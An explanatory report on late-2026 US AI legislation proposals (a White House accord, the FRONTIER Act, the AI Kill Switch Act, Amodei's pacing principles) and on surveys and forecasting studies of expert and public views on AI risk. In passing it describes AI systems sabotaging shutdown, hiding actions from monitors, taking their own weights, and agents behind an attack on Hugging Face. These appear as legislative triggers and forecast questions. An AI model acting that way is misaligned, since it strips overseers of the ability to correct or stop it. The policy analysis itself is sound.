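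Amodei and Sacks interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, thanks to Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text that Trump and the six executives signed supports Amodei's interpretation a little more than Sacks's, because it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

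### What the government now means by "Super Intelligence"

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling the government to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. He had earlier polled his followers on "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. The White House justified the change by saying that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the old term.

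The change makes an already difficult argument harder to follow. People in the safety camp use "superintelligence" for a future system more capable than people, and some of them want to ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). As the government uses the term, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would also cover a spam filter. Any such bill now has to define its terms carefully, and its opponents can easily misrepresent it.

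### Rival designs for binding rules

Several proposals made by the end of November would go further than the accord. They differ most over who examines the models, who can stop one, and whether states may still pass stricter laws.

| | Who tests | Who can block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, then an outside auditor it chooses | Only the company | Unaffected |
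| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the government | The government, but only when a catastrophe is imminent, according to Fathom | As introduced, bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies report incidents; officials can inspect whether they obeyed an order | The secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Lieu would reject federal standards that acted as a ceiling |
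| Amodei's five principles | Government agencies or third parties they license | Regulators, before release, training or internal use | A federal minimum; states may go further in most areas |

**The FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced this bill on 23 July, with the Republican Scott Franklin among its first co-sponsors. It grew out of a 269-page draft they published in June, which defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the draft, licensed auditors would have inspected the largest developers every six months, with full access to their staff and records, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules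 for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill scales the duties to the size of the developer.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for creating a market of competing verifiers in place of fixed testing methods. Companies could shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent this, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, but only after someone had discovered the poor work. Fathom wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, not just when a disaster was near.

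The bill's effect on the states divides its sponsors' own parties. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Whatever rules Congress chose would then replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is close to what the Leading the Future network had been spending money to achieve. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. She has not yet published legislative text.

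The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in a year. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary of Homeland Security would issue an order after an incident and the company would carry it out, so the government would not hold a switch of its own. The order would have to fit the danger, so officials might start by restricting one capability or cutting the model's computing power. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

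An order could follow if a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, or if unintended conduct causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An order could also follow if a system pursues a goal that its developer never intended. Read literally, that would include every agent that cheats on a task, so much depends on the secretary's judgement.

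Thierer fears that officials would misuse the power and that companies would do only the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed on safety. Misuse became a more concrete worry in August, when a federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its speech. A secretary with a shutdown power could do more damage to a disfavoured company than Pete Hegseth did, though the bill requires the secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

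The bill also would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A kill switch would not have helped much that week either, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

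**Amodei's five principles.** On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation. Its five principles are:

- risk assessments before a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, with public reports of serious incidents
- compulsory tests and audits by the government or by organisations it licenses, with power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk
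- evaluators with employee-like access inside each company
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities, and power to stop training or release when a company does not meet them

The first two principles go beyond the framework Anthropic published in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes that framework as aimed at developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations and spend or earn large sums. The new outline also covers models that never leave the company, which closes the gap the July attack exposed.

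The newest idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before each model can help build its successor. However fast AI research becomes, a line of models built this way could have no more than about six generations a year, or four with the longer wait. An intelligence explosion requires the time between generations to keep shrinking, and the rule would stop it from shrinking below two or three months. People would have that time to study each model, and the regulator could extend it.

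A company could still take larger steps between waits. It might also release a series of small improvements, none big enough to count as a much more capable model. Inspectors would have to decide what counts and be able to see which model was doing the research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety work. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for everyone. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

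The outline drew criticism from both directions. Hot Air repeated the charge of regulatory capture and quoted a joke that the essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". The charge fits the blocking power, which experienced companies would find easier to handle. But the outline would also let states add burdens beyond the federal minimum and would preserve liability in court, and neither fits the charge well. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

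Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He thinks Meta or xAI could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. He argues that Anthropic could too, because it wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy for real decisions. He also thinks Amodei still has not explained why he believes AI can be built safely at all, or how Anthropic would find out if AI could not be built safely.

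### Where matters stand in December

Congress has not yet turned any of these designs into law. Eleven bills drawn from Obernolte and Trahan's June package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, and told Bloomberg Government that this was possible.

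If it is not, the Democrats will set the House's agenda, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His position on preemption leaves room for a bargain. He accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he thinks states should still be able to go further. Companies that want to avoid 50 sets of rules will have to decide whether a federal minimum is worth having if states can still add their own requirements.

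The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In June he let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the accord, which includes a sentence about writing audits into law.

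## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Trump's allies traced the fear of AI to a single movement, and reporters usually describe the wider argument as a fight between camps. Surveys help test both ideas because they include thousands of researchers who never appear in the press.

Most of those researchers do not fit easily into a camp. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how much risk and how much benefit they saw. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest group, 41 percent, saw a great deal of both. Another 21 percent were mainly positive. Dario Amodei would belong to the largest group, and so might many people who oppose his plan for pacing.

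Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something closer to two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who answered rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that the risks were overstated and that anyone could switch off an AI that misbehaved. Field contrasts this "controllable tool" view with an "uncontrollable agent" view, whose holders expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

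The clusters are loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in answers. The camps also overlap. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Safety researchers differed from academics on whether people can always turn an AI off (an average of 1.29 against 2.93), but hardly at all on whether self-preservation drives will emerge (3.71 against 3.35). These comparisons are fragile, because all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven members.

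Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about survival and resources, or knew it only by name. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. But worried people are also more likely to learn the concepts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship.

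### What researchers fear

The most quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, conducted before AI agents could do much. According to the group's *FAQ* on its method, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, paid people to respond and heard from 2,778, or 15 percent. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

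Critics suspected that worried people had been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer, and it also weakens Field's idea that people are calm because they are unfamiliar with the subject. It does not address a complaint from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation, and guessed that busy senior people often do.

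O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name their own concerns rather than estimate the probability of risks chosen by someone else. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to about 4 percent of those emailed. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Considering AI as a whole, 87 percent thought its benefits at least matched its risks.

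The 3 percent figure shows what people rank highest and the 5 percent figure shows how likely they think an event is, so the two are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fake news, which already exists.

Newer evidence is more limited. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, a sample small enough for chance alone to shift a result by ten points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 64 percent found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 49 percent expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and 29 percent expected it to be bad. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic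 risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half.

### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

Surveys can show that people disagree but cannot explain why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find the cause by having the two sides work together.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a follow-up study, which ran in April and May 2023.

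The organisers chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between the groups cannot show how common either view is. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

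Participants on both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI, and they could question experts from DeepMind, a British research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

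The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, so the sceptics' arguments had not persuaded them.

By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. The sceptics thought that extinction required many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard and that a theory needs real examples behind it. The concerned group pointed to fast progress, the lack of a solution to alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry. By then the sceptics had spent weeks on the concepts that Field wants people to learn, but they had hardly changed their minds.

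#### Which questions would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might shift someone's estimate. They made forecasts on the most promising ones. Each person gave the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then worked out the risk if it did not:

risk if not = (present risk − chance of event × risk if it happens) / (1 − chance of event)

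Suppose someone puts the present risk at 20 percent, the chance of an event at 35 percent and the risk after it at 28 percent. If the event does not happen, their estimate must fall to 15.7 percent. The formula also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot give more than a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

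The table gives median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not fit the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Their risk if it happens / if not | Chance, sceptics | Their risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
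| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| A six-month pause | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Learning the answer to the question about copying and shutdown would narrow the disagreement more than any other answer, but only by about 5 percent for a typical pair. Each group also put great weight on whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would respond much more to a demonstration of dangerous behaviour than to an argument.

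The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to such a demonstration than any earlier event, though some of the agents ended their own runs instead of resisting shutdown. Both groups thought the event in the mathematics row was unlikely by 2030. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but neither group had expected a success in mathematics to change its estimate much.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned saw a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics a 30 percent chance, of a severely bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics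 assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

Large differences in probability estimates did not always lead to different views on policy. One sceptic called a 1 percent risk high. Another participant thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance.

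### Forecasts since 2025

Past accuracy has not shown whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the questions asked in 2022 that had been settled by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. These short-range forecasts are also weak evidence of how well either group can predict events as far off as 2100.

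The Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

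Expectations about speed therefore make about a fivefold difference. The two groups in 2023 ended more than 160-fold apart, though on a somewhat different question, so expectations about speed before 2030 can explain only a small part of their gap.

Superforecasters are no longer reliably calmer about AI than experts. They estimated a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. They also expected faster progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

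### How much effective altruism shapes the evidence

People linked to effective altruism paid for some of this research and helped to run it. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 collaboration, and Page Hedley, now a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, worked on its data analysis and editing. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the 5 percent figure focuses on existential risk.

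These links could influence which questions people ask, but there is little sign that they determined the answers. The collaboration's results did not favour its funder, since the concerned members lowered their estimates by five points and the sceptics barely raised theirs. In the AI Impacts survey, only 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the median of 5 percent reflects a much wider group than the safety community.

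These surveys measured opinions, not how far the movement dominates safety research. Measuring that would require tracing grants, jobs and citations across the whole field. The Stanford Review listed examples of funding ties, but they aren't enough to calculate a share.

### Why a single probability misleads

Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in one version and one in 15 million in another that used odds and different examples. In late 2025 the institute corrected one of its headline results. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it had presented 23 percent as the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to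 reality.

Answers depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

Individual researchers' estimates are also hard to compare, and averaging them would not be meaningful, because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) also cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly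 said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The public estimates do not represent the companies' staff either. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that interviews about the risk mostly feature former employees, because colleagues discourage current ones from speaking and some need permission, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the companies are not using fear as marketing. The silent employees' views remain unknown, since someone who sees little danger also has little reason to give an interview.

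In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between chance and ignorance. For example, if only three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the hidden sides. Someone who judges by the visible sides alone would say one in three. One in six, one in three and four in six are all reasonable answers.

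Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. Someone who states a 25 percent risk and thinks the evidence is complete could give 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Someone who states the same risk but knows almost nothing, and finds the little evidence against catastrophe three times as strong as the evidence for it, could give 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first person has a reason to weigh costs and benefits now, while the second has a reason to pay for research and perhaps to seek more time for it.

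### What the public wants

Many Americans were worried about AI before the events of 2026. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Those who answered "somewhat likely" were probably expressing unease more than estimating a probability above one half, because the public members of the forecasting panel gave only a 35 percent chance to a far smaller event, an AI disaster with 50 deaths by 2050.

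Support for slowing AI depends on the choices that pollsters offer:

| Poll | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator exists and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
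| National poll quoted by Mowshowitz, autumn 2026 | Slowing or stopping | Nearly 80% favour one or the other |

Common Dreams published the first result, in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can hardly explain it. The question described a bill with a purpose and an end point, which makes a pause easier to accept. Politico's pollsters instead asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already advanced enough and continuing work that could bring great benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A poll that combines support for slowing with support for stopping will therefore make a halt look more popular than it is.

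The parties' voters differ less over AI than their leaders do. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the Politico survey, 17 percent on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent did not. Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 percent across the six countries.

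Competition with China makes some of these voters less cautious about AI. Nearly half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should not give up its lead in AI even if keeping it meant taking risks. About as many wanted a pause, so some may have supported both. The Democratic pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after his questions mentioned the risk from China. The two results do not conflict, because government action can mean much less than a pause.

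Shor also asked voters how important AI was to them. AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, after its importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In NBC's exit poll seven weeks later, most voters called AI and data centres at least a major factor. Part of that difference may be a real change, but voters can also call an issue important more easily when asked about it alone than when choosing among 39.
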